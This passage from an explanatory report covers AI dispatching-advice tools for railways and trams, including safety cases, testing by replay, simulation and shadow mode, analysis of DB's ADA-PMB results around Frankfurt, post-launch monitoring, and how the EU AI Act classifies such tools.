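| Closures | Signaller has confirmed the list in the past ten minutes | Requests confirmation before it shows a diversion |
| Vehicles | Height, weight and power supply known | Leaves the train out of all diversions |
| People | No report of anyone on the track or of a train stuck away from a platform | Withdraws advice for that location and alerts the dispatcher |
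| Time | At least 130 seconds left, enough for an override in the earlier example | Removes the recommendation |

Software can check the positions, the traffic and the time by itself, but it can't take account of people on the track or a second blockage until somebody enters a report. The definition of the domain therefore needs a rule about who enters the report and how quickly. Until that person does so, the tool may be outside its domain while the screen looks normal.

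A strict domain makes the tool safer but less useful. If 40 of last year's 100 serious disruptions involved a second blockage, this tool would have offered no solution for those 40. An operator should count these disruptions in its own records before buying the tool, because dispatchers probably want help most in these cases.

The domain also has to change with the transport network. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn of data drift, in which live data diverge from the training data, and note that retraining can require a slow and costly revision of the domain. A new tram stop or a rebuilt junction, as in Karlsruhe, should trigger a review even if the statistics show no problem yet.

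### Who provides the evidence

A supplier usually sells the same tool to several control centres. EN 50129 therefore separates the generic safety case for a product from the specific one for its use in a particular place. The supplier can show once that the tool withdraws advice based on old positions, but each operator has to show that its staff enter closures in time and that its bridges are in the database.

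The supplier gives the operator conditions of use, such as "the operator enters every closure within two minutes". Under the regulation, a hazard passed to another party counts as controlled only when that party has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. A supplier therefore cannot treat a hazard as controlled just by writing that the dispatcher will notice the error. The operator has to accept that task and show that dispatchers can do it.

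Most of the evidence for the interlocking already exists in its own safety case. The engineer still has to show that a request that began as a recommendation goes through the same checks as any other. Testers could send conflicting requests to a copy of the interlocking. By the rule of thumb above, 18,000 refusals without a failure would support an upper limit of one failure in 6,000 conflicting requests, and the test would take five hours at one request a second. The test would cover only the kinds of conflict that the testers thought of.

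No one can test tram drivers or dispatchers 18,000 times. The operator needs to test them in simulator exercises with planted errors, and should claim only what a small number of trials can support.

### Does an advisory tool need a safety rating?

Suppliers can argue that an advisory tool does not need a safety integrity level (SIL), because a person makes the decision and the interlocking prevents collisions. The regulation partly supports this, since its strictest targets apply only to failures that lead directly to an accident. Another argument is that, since EN 50716 advises against machine learning at every SIL, requiring one could keep useful tools out of control centres without making anyone safer.

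The standard defines software as safety-related if the safety argument for the system uses at least one of the software's properties. The calculation with 20 recommendations an hour relies on two such properties, because it assumes that only 1 per cent of the tool's recommendations are wrong and that only one in 1,000 of those is dangerous. An operator that puts these figures in its safety case can't also claim that the tool isn't safety-related.

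To leave the tool unrated, the operator needs a safety argument that holds however bad the advice is. It has one for conflicting routes. Even if the tool recommended a conflicting route every minute and controllers always accepted it, the interlocking would reject each request until the interlocking itself failed. The hazard rate from conflicting routes therefore could not exceed the interlocking's own hazard rate, which is below 10⁻⁸ an hour at SIL 4.

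The argument does not work for the low tunnel, the low bridge or the stranded train. If the tool gave dangerous advice of this kind every few minutes, dispatchers would eventually let some of it through, and no equipment would stop it.

The operator can deal with these hazards without giving the whole tool a SIL. A small separate program could compare each train's height with the clearance on the proposed route and block any diversion where the train wouldn't fit. Because this program consists of a few fixed rules, engineers could develop it to the necessary SIL and leave the learned model outside the safety argument. The program would need its own verified data on trains and tunnels, or it would repeat the tool's mistake. EN 50716 recommends a similar technique, called a safety bag, at all four SILs.

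There is also a level below SIL 1, called Basic Integrity. EN 50716 requires at least this level for software functions with a small effect on safety, and ordinary quality assurance for those with none. At Basic Integrity, the standard neither recommends machine learning nor advises against it, and the 2026 edition of EN 50129 provides for a shorter "safety report" on such functions. Basic Integrity seems a reasonable minimum for a tool whose advice could contribute to a stranding, provided the operator has other measures against the hazard.

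Whether a railway's safety depends on an advisory tool can change without any change to the software. Suppose signallers stop checking the height of diverted trains because the tool has always been right about it. Safety then depends on the tool, whatever its rating, and the operator must either restore the check or assess the tool again.

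## Testing the tool before and during use

A safety case depends on figures, such as how often the tool gives wrong advice, that an operator can obtain only by testing. The operator must also test whether the tool reduces delay, which the safety case does not cover. Testing starts with recorded data, where mistakes do no harm, and moves gradually to live traffic.

### Replay and simulation

In a replay, testers feed the tool the data from a past disruption minute by minute, as the control centre received it. They can check whether the tool finds a plan in time, whether the plan uses a closed track, and whether its advice keeps changing back and forth. They can also repeat the same disruption after every update, which they cannot do in a live test.

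A replay cannot show what an untried measure would have done. In the 17:10 accident, the dispatcher split the tram line at 17:22. Suppose the tool would have sent every second tram along the parallel street instead. The recording shows how the split line performed, but not whether the parallel street could have handled the extra trams. The recording also becomes less and less useful as input after 17:22, because it shows trams turning back when, under the tool's plan, some of them would have kept going. Testers can therefore examine the tool's first departure from what happened, but not the ten decisions that would have followed.

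According to Richta's 2023 presentation, ADA-PMB's developers began validating its algorithms in the laboratory in 2016, using operating data from the line between Offenburg and Basel. The first live trial began four years later, in October 2020.

A simulator calculates the outcome that a replay can't show. Testers can run the same accident twice, once with the split line and once with the diversion, and they can simulate disruptions that have never occurred. They can also delete a closure from the input or freeze the train positions to check whether the tool withdraws its advice.

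However, the simulator may contain the same errors as the tool. Suppose both allow three minutes for a tram to turn back, but on a crowded street it takes six. The tool's plan will then work in every simulated run and fail in service. Testers should first simulate past days with the measures that dispatchers took. If the simulator cannot reproduce the recorded delays, testers should not rely heavily on its results for untried measures.

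Small tests also don't show whether a tool will work at larger scale. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AI traffic management of the future* concludes from tests with up to 35 trains that its learning method should scale well to larger networks, which is promising but still an extrapolation.

Simulators can test people as well as software. *Use case specification and requirement specification for disruption management* (Pietranera, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to try out a new control-centre display in complex simulated disruptions and measure operators' workload and situation awareness (how well they know what is going on). But dispatchers in a simulator know that no passengers are waiting, so they may read advice more patiently than they would at work.

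### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data but its output does not affect operations. Testers learn whether the data arrive in time, how often the solver misses its deadline on a bad day, and how many recommendations an hour a dispatcher would have to read. The results may well be worse than in a replay, because archived data often include later corrections.

Shadow mode can't show what an untried measure would have done either, because nobody carries out the tool's advice. It also takes a long time to cover rare events. If a line has one serious disruption a month, three months of shadow mode provide three cases. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the safety case, testers need 60 such disruptions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the tool fails in fewer than 5 per cent of them, which would take five years. For serious disruptions, the operator will have to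 rely mainly on simulation and should say so in the safety case.

### From one pilot to the next

A pilot is the first stage at which the tool's advice changes how trains run. It shows whether dispatchers read the advice and can carry it out, and it reveals problems the developers had not thought of. But staff who helped develop the tool may use it more willingly than colleagues who receive it later.

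A successful pilot does not always lead to regular use. Deutsche Bahn's earlier tool used fixed rules to resolve conflicts between two trains at a time, and control centres tested it for a year in 2011 and 2012. Richta, Rittner and Große (2022), in *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*, report that it proved useful to dispatchers in the test. The railway never put it into regular use, although its algorithms have helped give drivers speed advice since 2018.

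ADA-PMB's first pilot covered part of the Berlin S-Bahn, where trains run at the same speeds. Until April 2022, the developers kept adding functions that the control centre had asked for, so comparing the first and second years would have meant comparing different versions of the tool. In November 2022, DB extended the tool to mixed traffic between Frankfurt and Hanau, with about 500 train journeys a day. In mid-2023 it added another rail approach to Frankfurt, with more than 2,200 a day.

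Zieger and Richta explain that DB InfraGO extended the tool in stages because it was unsure how well the tool would perform and whether staff would accept it. Each new site also tests the data, because ADA-PMB needs a more exact model of the tracks than manual dispatching does. Richta and colleagues expected to have to correct the model in places wherever they installed the tool. An error rate measured on one line is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the next until somebody has checked the data there.

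Pilots can end, too. Richta's September 2025 presentation marks the one in Berlin as finished, without giving a reason.

### What DB measured around Frankfurt

DB's bottleneck management team for Frankfurt studied ADA-PMB's advice on the order of trains where two lines merge. Trains ran in the advised order in 70 per cent of cases (the 7,183 against 3,048 mentioned earlier). When they did, their relative position was about 100 seconds better on average.

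At each location, the analysts estimated the average change in relative position, which is how far a train is ahead of or behind its timetable. If trains lost 180 seconds on average when they ran in a different order and 80 seconds when they ran in the advised order, the improvement would be 100 seconds. This is the difference between two groups of cases, not a reduction in lateness compared with before the pilot.

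It also doesn't measure the effect of having the tool, because a dispatcher who never looked at the recommendation but chose the same order would count as having followed it. If the advised order saves 100 seconds but the tool changes the dispatcher's choice in only one case in ten, the tool saves an average of 10 seconds per case.

The effect varied greatly between places. It was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station and on the north side of Hanau, where, according to the presentation, the assessment took place at the start or end of a journey. A train that is just setting out has had little chance to gain or lose time, so the method may miss some of the effect there. An operator choosing where to install the tool needs separate figures for each place, because an average of 100 seconds could come from 300 seconds at one junction and nothing at two equally busy ones.

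The comparison would be misleading if dispatchers followed the advice mainly in easy cases. This is a real possibility, because they are especially likely not to use recommendations under heavy stress. In the following invented example, the order of the trains makes no difference.

| | Average time lost in either order | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 25 seconds | 5,400 | 600 |
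| Hard cases | 200 seconds | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Total | | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The average loss in each group is

followed: (5,400 × 25 + 1,600 × 200) / 7,000 = 65 seconds

not followed: (600 × 25 + 2,400 × 200) / 3,000 = 165 seconds

The advised order appears to save 100 seconds, although the advice is worthless. As in Frankfurt, 70 per cent of cases matched the advised order.

The error could also go the other way. If dispatchers reject advice mostly when they have information the tool lacks, their own order may do well in those cases, which would make the advice look less useful than it was where they followed it. Comparing cases at the same place with similar delays and a similar number of conflicts would remove part of the problem. Richta's presentation doesn't include this comparison, a margin of error or the dates of the study.

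The figures also date from March 2024 at the latest, when Deutsche Bahn presented the same 70 per cent and 100 seconds, so they probably do not cover later pilots such as Munich–Lindau. In March 2026 the Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn cited an improvement of "up to" 100 seconds on local pilot lines, which turns the average into a maximum. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* reports that the tool now covers four busy regions, including lines in North Rhine-Westphalia, but gives no new measurement of delay. The Frankfurt study is still the best published evidence on ADA-PMB. It shows that the advised order was associated with less delay, but it remains unclear whether the tool caused any of the improvement.

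### A fairer trial

A fairer trial would show dispatchers the advice on randomly chosen days. Analysts would then compare all trains on those days with all trains on the other days, whether or not dispatchers followed the advice. Dispatchers could still reject any of the advice, but their choices would no longer determine which group a difficult case falls into.

It is better to turn the advice on or off for whole days than for single recommendations, because one merging decision affects the next, while most delays disappear overnight. On days without advice, the tool should keep calculating in shadow mode, without showing controllers its recommendations. Its log would show how many conflicts arose, so analysts could compare difficult days with advice to difficult days without it.

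The operator should publish its measures before the trial starts, or it may be tempted to pick the most flattering ones afterwards. DB InfraGO's *Messmethodik und Verfahrensschritte bei der Bewertung des Pilotverfahrens* (2026) sets out such a method for a different pilot, covering the punctuality of individual trains and congestion, including how trains on the pilot line affect one another. For a dispatching tool, the main measure should be passengers' delay at their destinations, even outside the trial area. Otherwise an area could improve its figures by passing its delays on to a neighbouring one. The results should also include the longest waits, trains stuck away from platforms, and each train company's delay.

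The length of the trial depends on how much delay varies from day to day. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a common rule of thumb is

days in each group = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Suppose the average delay per passenger has a standard deviation of 120 seconds between days, and the tool saves 30 seconds. The trial then needs 16 × (120/30)² = 256 days with advice and 256 without. Ten lines could provide these 512 days in a little over seven weeks if they were independent, but a storm affects several lines at once, so the trial would have to run longer. Detecting an effect of 10 seconds would take nine times as many days.

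DB InfraGO has a good opportunity for such a trial. The taskforce's plan called for at least ten pilot lines in 2026 and a staged rollout to about 10 to 20 sections of line from 2027, supervised by the Bundesnetzagentur. If the company chose the order of the sections at random, those still waiting could serve as a comparison group at almost no extra cost.

Dispatchers may object to losing the advice on half the days. But nobody yet knows how much it helps, and those days would also give them regular practice working without it.

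### London, Dubai and Europe's Rail

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. A UK government guidance page, *How a signalling company used AI to help trains run on time*, describes a system that forecasts delays up to an hour ahead and suggests alternative platforms to controllers. According to the page, the system cut total lateness at all London stations by up to 200 minutes a day. Assuming 4,000 trains a day arrived at those stations, this would be at most three seconds per train on average, though a few trains may have gained much more. The page doesn't name the company, date the result or explain how it was measured. It also doesn't state whether the company reached its goal of raising the share of punctual trains from 82 to 90 per cent.

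In Dubai, early bus departures have fallen by more than 68 per cent since the control centre introduced its AI dashboards, according to Gulf News. Early departures are easy to count, and they matter to passengers who arrive on time and find the bus gone. But Gulf News gives no starting figure, so the fall could be roughly from 1,000 to 320 or from 50 to 16. It may also have happened simply because supervisors began to pay more attention to drivers who leave early. The figure is weak evidence of how good the tool's advice is during disruptions, for which Gulf News reports only that the centre can now send out buses quickly when the metro fails.

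Europe's Rail has two disruption tools at the demonstration stage. One guides staff through the steps after an equipment failure and checks actions against a digital model of the railway before anyone carries them out. Its 2026 demonstration uses data collected on real infrastructure. The other is the module that plans replacement buses and taxis. Europe's Rail rates it at technology readiness level 7 of 9, which normally means a prototype demonstrated in real operation, but also describes it as running in a demonstration environment with real data. Europe's Rail lists faster decisions and lower costs as expected benefits but reports no measured results.

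The demonstrations were not designed to prove such benefits. Pietranera and colleagues graded each requirement from 1 to 5 by how important it was to include in a demonstration, and left later documents to explain which ones the partners would drop. A successful demonstration will show that the chosen functions work together, but an operator would still need a trial to find out whether passengers arrive any earlier.

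### What to monitor after launch

A tool that passed every test can later perform worse even if nobody modifies it, because the network, the timetable and the people who enter the data change. ADA-PMB has a dashboard for continuously monitoring its performance. The limits in the following table are invented, and each operator would have to set its own.

| What to monitor | How to measure it | When to act |
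|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Age of vehicle positions; time between the report of a closure and its entry | Positions more than 30 seconds old: withdraw the advice that depends on them |
| Late or missing advice | Share of runs with no usable plan, counted separately for serious disruptions | Five failed runs in a row: show "no result" and the prepared plans |
| Acceptance by situation | Share accepted by place, type of measure and volume of traffic | Sudden rise or fall: ask the dispatchers why |
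| Passenger delay | Actual delay compared with the tool's forecast | Clearly worse than forecast for four weeks: return to shadow mode |
| Network and timetable | Planned changes compared with the tool's own map and timetable | Unchecked change takes effect: exclude that section |
| Near misses | Routes the interlocking refused; trains stuck away from platforms; dangerous advice that staff caught | Advice could have injured somebody: suspend that type of advice |
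| Security of data feeds | Unknown senders; impossible jumps in position; disagreement between two sources | Suspected tampering: suspend the tool and cut the connection |

The share of recommendations that dispatchers accept varies by chance from week to week. If they normally accept 70 per cent of 200 weekly recommendations, the figure will usually fall between about 64 and 76 per cent. A drop to 66 per cent is within that range and means little, but a drop to 55 per cent needs an explanation. At a junction with only 20 recommendations a week, the range is about 50 to 90 per cent, so it may take months to detect a change. A rise deserves as much attention as a fall, because it may mean that dispatchers have stopped checking the recommendations.

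A person has to report near misses. If a dispatcher rejects a diversion because the train is too tall for the tunnel, the log records only an ordinary refusal. A button labelled "this could have hurt someone" would let dispatchers flag such cases and reviewers find them the same day.

Attackers could misuse a dispatching tool without touching any signalling equipment. A false closure report could make it recommend diverting every train away from an open line. Comparing each feed with an independent source, such as a tram's reported position with data from the track equipment, helps to detect this. If nobody at the scene has confirmed a closure, staff should also phone to check before the tool changes its advice for a whole line.

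### Suspending and restarting the tool

The supervisor on duty should be able to suspend the tool without asking the supplier or a manager. If a fault comes from local data, such as a wrong track map, suspending the tool in that area is enough. If it could come from the software, every control centre using the same version has to suspend the tool, because each may have the same fault. When the supervisor can't tell which it is, the wider suspension is safer.

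The tool can usually continue in shadow mode while engineers look for the fault, unless they suspect an attack. Somebody other than the supervisor should approve the restart, after the engineers have found the cause and replayed the incident with the correction in place. A week without further trouble is not enough to justify a restart, since the fault may appear only when two particular lines close at the same time.

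### Retesting after an update

The amount of retesting after an update should depend on how the update could change the tool's advice, so a few altered lines of code can need more retesting than a new screen design.

| Change | Tests before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the display | Short simulator exercise with dispatchers |
| New track layout or timetable | Check of the map on site, then replays adapted to the new layout |
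| New weights in the objective | All replays, with results for each train company |
| Retrained model or new solver version | All replays, simulation with faulty data, several weeks in shadow mode |
| New type of recommendation | Every stage, including a new pilot |

For the replays, the operator needs a permanent collection of past disruptions, and should add every incident in which the tool gave bad advice. The operator should check where a new version does worse, as well as its average result. A new version might produce a better plan than the old one in 480 of 500 replays and a worse one in 20. If all 20 involve a blocked terminus, the operator shouldn't install the version on lines where this happens often. An independent tester should keep part of the collection hidden from the developers, who may otherwise gradually tune the tool to pass the test.

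Even an update that cannot produce an invalid plan needs these tests. For example, a retrained model could produce poorer hints, causing more of ADA-PMB's runs to miss the 60-second limit. Testers would notice this only if they ran the replays on the same hardware as the control centre uses.

Shadow mode is especially useful for updates because the old version can keep advising dispatchers while the new one runs on the same live data. Engineers can then examine each case where their outputs differ. When the new version goes live, one control centre should use it before the others do, with the old version ready to restore.

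An urgent security update can't wait several weeks. The operator could run the replays overnight, install the update the next morning, and limit the tool to simple measures such as short holds until the remaining tests are complete. If even the replays would take too long, dispatchers should work without the tool until the replays are finished.

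## Which laws apply

In the European Union, the legal duties for an AI decision support tool depend mainly on whether it is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. If it is, most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops the tool or puts its name on it, and on the deployer, here the transport operator. Other laws apply whether or not the tool is high-risk.

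A tool can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists uses, such as managing road traffic. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the directive on rail interoperability. A bus tool and a mainline rail tool that do the same job can therefore come under different rules.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interprets both routes and gives examples. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*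 (2026), which changed a central definition in July.

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation. The Karlsruhe prototype clearly does this, but a bus-holding rule written by a person does not. ADA-PMB is a harder case because its core is a mathematical solver, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on defining AI exclude some conventional optimisation systems. However, the July amendment lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among the types of AI that assessment bodies can apply to assess, and ADA-PMB also uses machine learning for its hints. DB InfraGO would therefore be unwise to assume that the solver exempts ADA-PMB from the Act.

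### What makes a tool a safety component

For dispatching advice, both routes depend on whether the tool is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The amendment adds that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of service efficiency, performance optimisation or user assistance is not a safety component. Under the next paragraph, however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A summary by ERTICO, an industry association for intelligent transport, mentions the exemption but not this limit. A supplier who read only the summary might conclude that every punctuality tool is exempt.

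The European Commission's draft illustrates the difference with gas appliances. Software that optimises combustion is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance is built so that a software failure could release carbon monoxide. Software that schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave people cold or with a higher bill.

Dispatching advice that creates conflicting routes causes only delay, which does not count as danger, but advice that sends a vehicle into a tunnel too low for it or strands a train could injure people. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, but it counts late outputs as failures and serious psychological trauma as harm to health. The last two points matter when passengers are stuck in a crowded train.

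The supplier largely controls the outcome of the first test, because its instructions, technical documents and sales material define the intended purpose. If the supplier advertises a punctuality tool as making operation safer, the tool could therefore become a safety component. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not help if the supplier promotes those uses elsewhere in its material. The same applies to a general-purpose language model that a supplier offers for any task in the control room.

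The second test depends on how the system is built and how it can fail, so much of the evidence will come from the hazard analysis in the safety case. However, the AI Act defines "safety component" independently of the railway standards, so a tool without a safety integrity level can still be a safety component under the Act.

### Buses and trams in road traffic

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions that the draft sets for this category. The tool must be intended as a safety component and serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a state must have designated the tool's deployer as a critical entity.

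Critical entities are organisations that provide essential services under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had to identify them by 17 July 2026, and public transport operators are among the candidates. Under the third condition, the same tool can be high-risk in a large city but not in a smaller one. A supplier that wants to sell to both cities will probably have to meet the high-risk requirements. An operator does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity, but it can demand a compliant product in its tender.

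The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "transport" as an example of critical infrastructure, but Annex III itself names only road traffic. Road traffic plausibly includes a tram that shares the street with cars, but it does not include a metro in its own tunnel. The rail interoperability directive excludes metros and trams, so a metro's dispatching tool may fall outside both routes, even if a wrong recommendation could strand a thousand people underground.

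The examples in European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* come closest to showing where the Commission would draw the line for a control centre.

| Example in the draft | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes | No | Provides insight without directly protecting anyone |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
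| Translates between control centre and drivers | Yes | Contributes to the safety of public transport |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | Only adds to the operator's options; a false warning causes no outage |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for a person to check | No | Enriches human decisions |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |

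The last two examples are hard to tell apart because staff who check an anomaly may then have to decide whether to shut something down. The explanation for the outage warning also covers only false alarms, but a missed warning could do more harm if staff have come to depend on the system.

Whether a service could run without a tool is a poor guide to what the Commission's draft includes. The Commission excludes traffic-flow analysis partly because traffic can run without it. But it includes a system that detects overweight vehicles on weak bridges, even though it describes that system as unnecessary for managing the bridge and compares it to an emergency button. A test that fits more of the examples is whether the tool changes something directly or is meant to protect people, though the translation tool fits only if a mistranslated instruction counts as a direct danger.

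### Mainline railways

Railways come under the Act through Annex I, which sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. The draft's railway example is an onboard train system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. The draft gives no example of dispatching advice.

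The second condition probably excludes most stand-alone dispatching tools. Under Directive (EU) 2016/797 on rail interoperability, independent bodies verify the structural parts of the railway, such as trackside signalling and trains. The directive treats traffic management as a functional part and requires no comparable verification for it. A tool that only displays advice in a control centre would therefore not be high-risk, even if its failure could endanger people, but one built into signalling equipment that needs verification could be. The system that Deutsche Bahn plans for Stuttgart links traffic management to automated driving, so it is more likely to be high-risk than today's ADA-PMB.

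Even a high-risk railway tool would escape most of the Act's direct duties. The interoperability directive is in Section B of Annex I, and for high-risk systems under Section B laws only a few articles of the Act apply:

- Article 6(1), which decides whether the system is high-risk
- Article 60a, on trials in real conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and set rules for existing systems and later reviews.

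None of these requires a railway to train the people who oversee a tool, or a supplier to document its data. Article 106 adds a paragraph to the interoperability directive. Under it, when the Commission adopts railway specifications that concern AI safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements will bind railways and their suppliers only once the Commission writes them into the specifications.

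Article 106 has applied since 27 July 2026, but the phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom. The list also covers only requirements for the system itself, not the deployer's duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool. The railway's own safety rules have to cover those duties.

The new Article 60a lets a member state allow real-world trials of high-risk AI in products under Section B laws, once the state has set up a framework and notified the Commission. The provider and the responsible authority must agree on a test plan, and the railway rules still apply during the trial. A pilot of an advisory system that is not high-risk does not need this procedure.

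### Four tools compared

The table classifies four invented tools under the law and the draft. The middle column assumes that the operator is a designated critical entity.

| Tool | Bus or street tram operator | Mainline railway |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a diversion | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Carries out a diversion once the dispatcher accepts it | Probably high-risk | Only as part of a product that needs third-party assessment |
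| Translates radio messages | High-risk | Only as part of a product that needs third-party assessment |
| Assigns work to drivers by individual behaviour | High-risk | High-risk |

**Suggesting a diversion.** A tool that recommends a side street for buses resembles the traffic-flow analysis, because it aims to shorten delays and the buses divert only when a dispatcher instructs the drivers. The low bridge weakens the case for this classification. The link between the advice and an accident is indirect if drivers follow routes they already know and the operator's rules keep double-deckers off low roads. That argument is much weaker if the same software also gives the drivers their directions.

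The definition gives suppliers an incentive to offer a less safe tool. If a supplier trains the tool to recognise low bridges and keep tall buses away from them, the tool becomes a safety component, because that function is meant to prevent harm. The supplier could avoid this classification by leaving the function out. The small fixed-rule program suggested for the safety case would avoid the problem, because it would probably not count as AI.

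**Carrying out a diversion.** Software that sends new routes to 20 buses and changes the passenger displays at a click does more than provide insight. The closest examples are the traffic lights and a traffic control system that gives some road users priority. The Commission includes that system partly because a malfunction could cause gridlock or obstruct ambulances, and 20 buses in a narrow street could do the same. The classification of diversion software is still uncertain, because its purpose is not safety and each driver can stop. An operator that is a critical entity should plan for the high-risk duties unless its hazard analysis gives good reasons not to.

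The operator could also become the provider. Suppose it buys a tool that only suggests diversions, then connects it to the control system so that accepting a suggestion carries out the diversion. If this changes the tool's intended purpose and makes it high-risk, the operator takes on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation. The original supplier must normally help with documents, known weaknesses and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The operator should settle the supplier's help in the contract before connecting the tool.

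**Translating radio messages.** Of the four tools, only this one directly matches an infrastructure example in the draft. It is high-risk, while a tool that reroutes half a bus network may not be, probably because a driver who hears "proceed" instead of "do not proceed" acts at once, and a dispatcher who doesn't speak the language cannot notice the mistake. Deutsche Bahn and SNCF developed a similar tool for cross-border trains, but Annex III does not name rail, so the duties for a translation tool differ between buses and trains.

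Annex III of the EU AI Act has a separate category for employment, which applies whether or not the system has a safety role or the operator is a critical entity. It covers AI that assigns tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a scheduler that ranks staff by punctuality, no-shows, declined shifts and customer ratings, then gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked. A system that ranked tram drivers this way would be high-risk in any city, as would one used on the railway.

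Software that finds a relief driver after the 17:10 accident falls outside the high-risk class if it checks only who is nearby, qualified and within the legal driving hours, because those facts do not describe how a driver behaves. It becomes high-risk if the supplier adds a score for how readily each driver accepted extra work in the past. An AI system that rates dispatchers by how often they follow its advice would also be high-risk.

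### Why human review does not change the class

The draft gives no general exemption to tools that leave the final decision to a person, though suppliers often argue that such tools are harmless. For example, it covers a recruitment tool whose users may review and override its rankings, because those rankings are a primary input to the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes this as a functional test of whether the AI meaningfully shapes the result.

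The Act requires every high-risk system to allow effective human oversight. If having a human reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, providers could avoid this requirement by claiming to have oversight already, and nobody would check whether the reviewer had the time or information to disagree with the system.

A provider also has to classify a tool before selling it, without knowing how each control centre will use it. One dispatcher may have to review ten recommendations an hour and another 60. If the classification depended on how well dispatchers checked the recommendations, it could change from one shift to the next.

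This is compatible with the grid examples, where the Commission excludes some warnings because a person checks them. In the Commission's view, those systems only supply information and have no direct safety function. The employment tools, by contrast, already fall within a listed use, and human review does not remove them from it. A dispatcher's check can still count indirectly if the safety case shows that it catches enough errors that a failure would not endanger anyone.

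The Act has a narrow exception for Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as software that checks whether an applicant's professional licence is valid. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals. McCann FitzGerald expects it to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects people does more than a minor procedural task.

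### Duties and dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 27 July 2026 | Article 106, on railway specifications |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, with the limits described above for rail |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

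The July amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows the Act's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, shows that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Suppliers now designing tools for December 2027 have to work largely from the text of the law.

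The provider of a high-risk tool under Annex III must manage risks throughout the tool's life, use suitable data, document the design and build in automatic logging. It must also ensure the tool has appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system. For infrastructure and employment tools, the provider assesses compliance itself. After launch, the provider must monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days.

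Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the tool so that the people overseeing it can

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The operator must assign oversight of the tool to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act sets no minimum decision time. The provider and operator must show whether a dispatcher who has 100 seconds can "effectively" oversee a tool, and they can use the practical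 conditions for an override to do so.

A tool already in use may stay outside these duties until its design changes significantly. The cut-off depends on when the first unit of the same type and model went on the market. A supplier that installs a bus tool in one city in November 2027 can sell the unchanged model to five more cities in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then change little, although dispatching tools need updates whenever the network changes. The amendment does not define how much retraining counts as a significant design change. A city that runs its own trams as a public authority has to comply by August 2030 even if the tool's design has not changed.

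Some duties do not depend on the high-risk class. Operators already have to take measures that help their staff understand AI, although the July amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The short list of articles that apply to high-risk railway tools does not include this duty, so among railway tools it applies directly only to those that are not high-risk. A railway should train its dispatchers in either case.

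The EU AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions from people's voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Karlsruhe dispatchers listen for how shaken a driver sounds, and a developer might want software to do the same. An operator would need a convincing safety case for the exception before using it.

### Other duties in the EU

**Safety.** The railway safety directive makes infrastructure managers and train companies responsible for operating safely and for controlling risks, including those that suppliers bring in. They keep this responsibility when they buy a tool from a vendor, and each must have a safety management system. A significant change requires the risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013, whatever the tool's classification under the AI Act. National law covers trams and metros. In Germany, the tramway regulation BOStrab makes a named operations manager responsible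 for safe operation.

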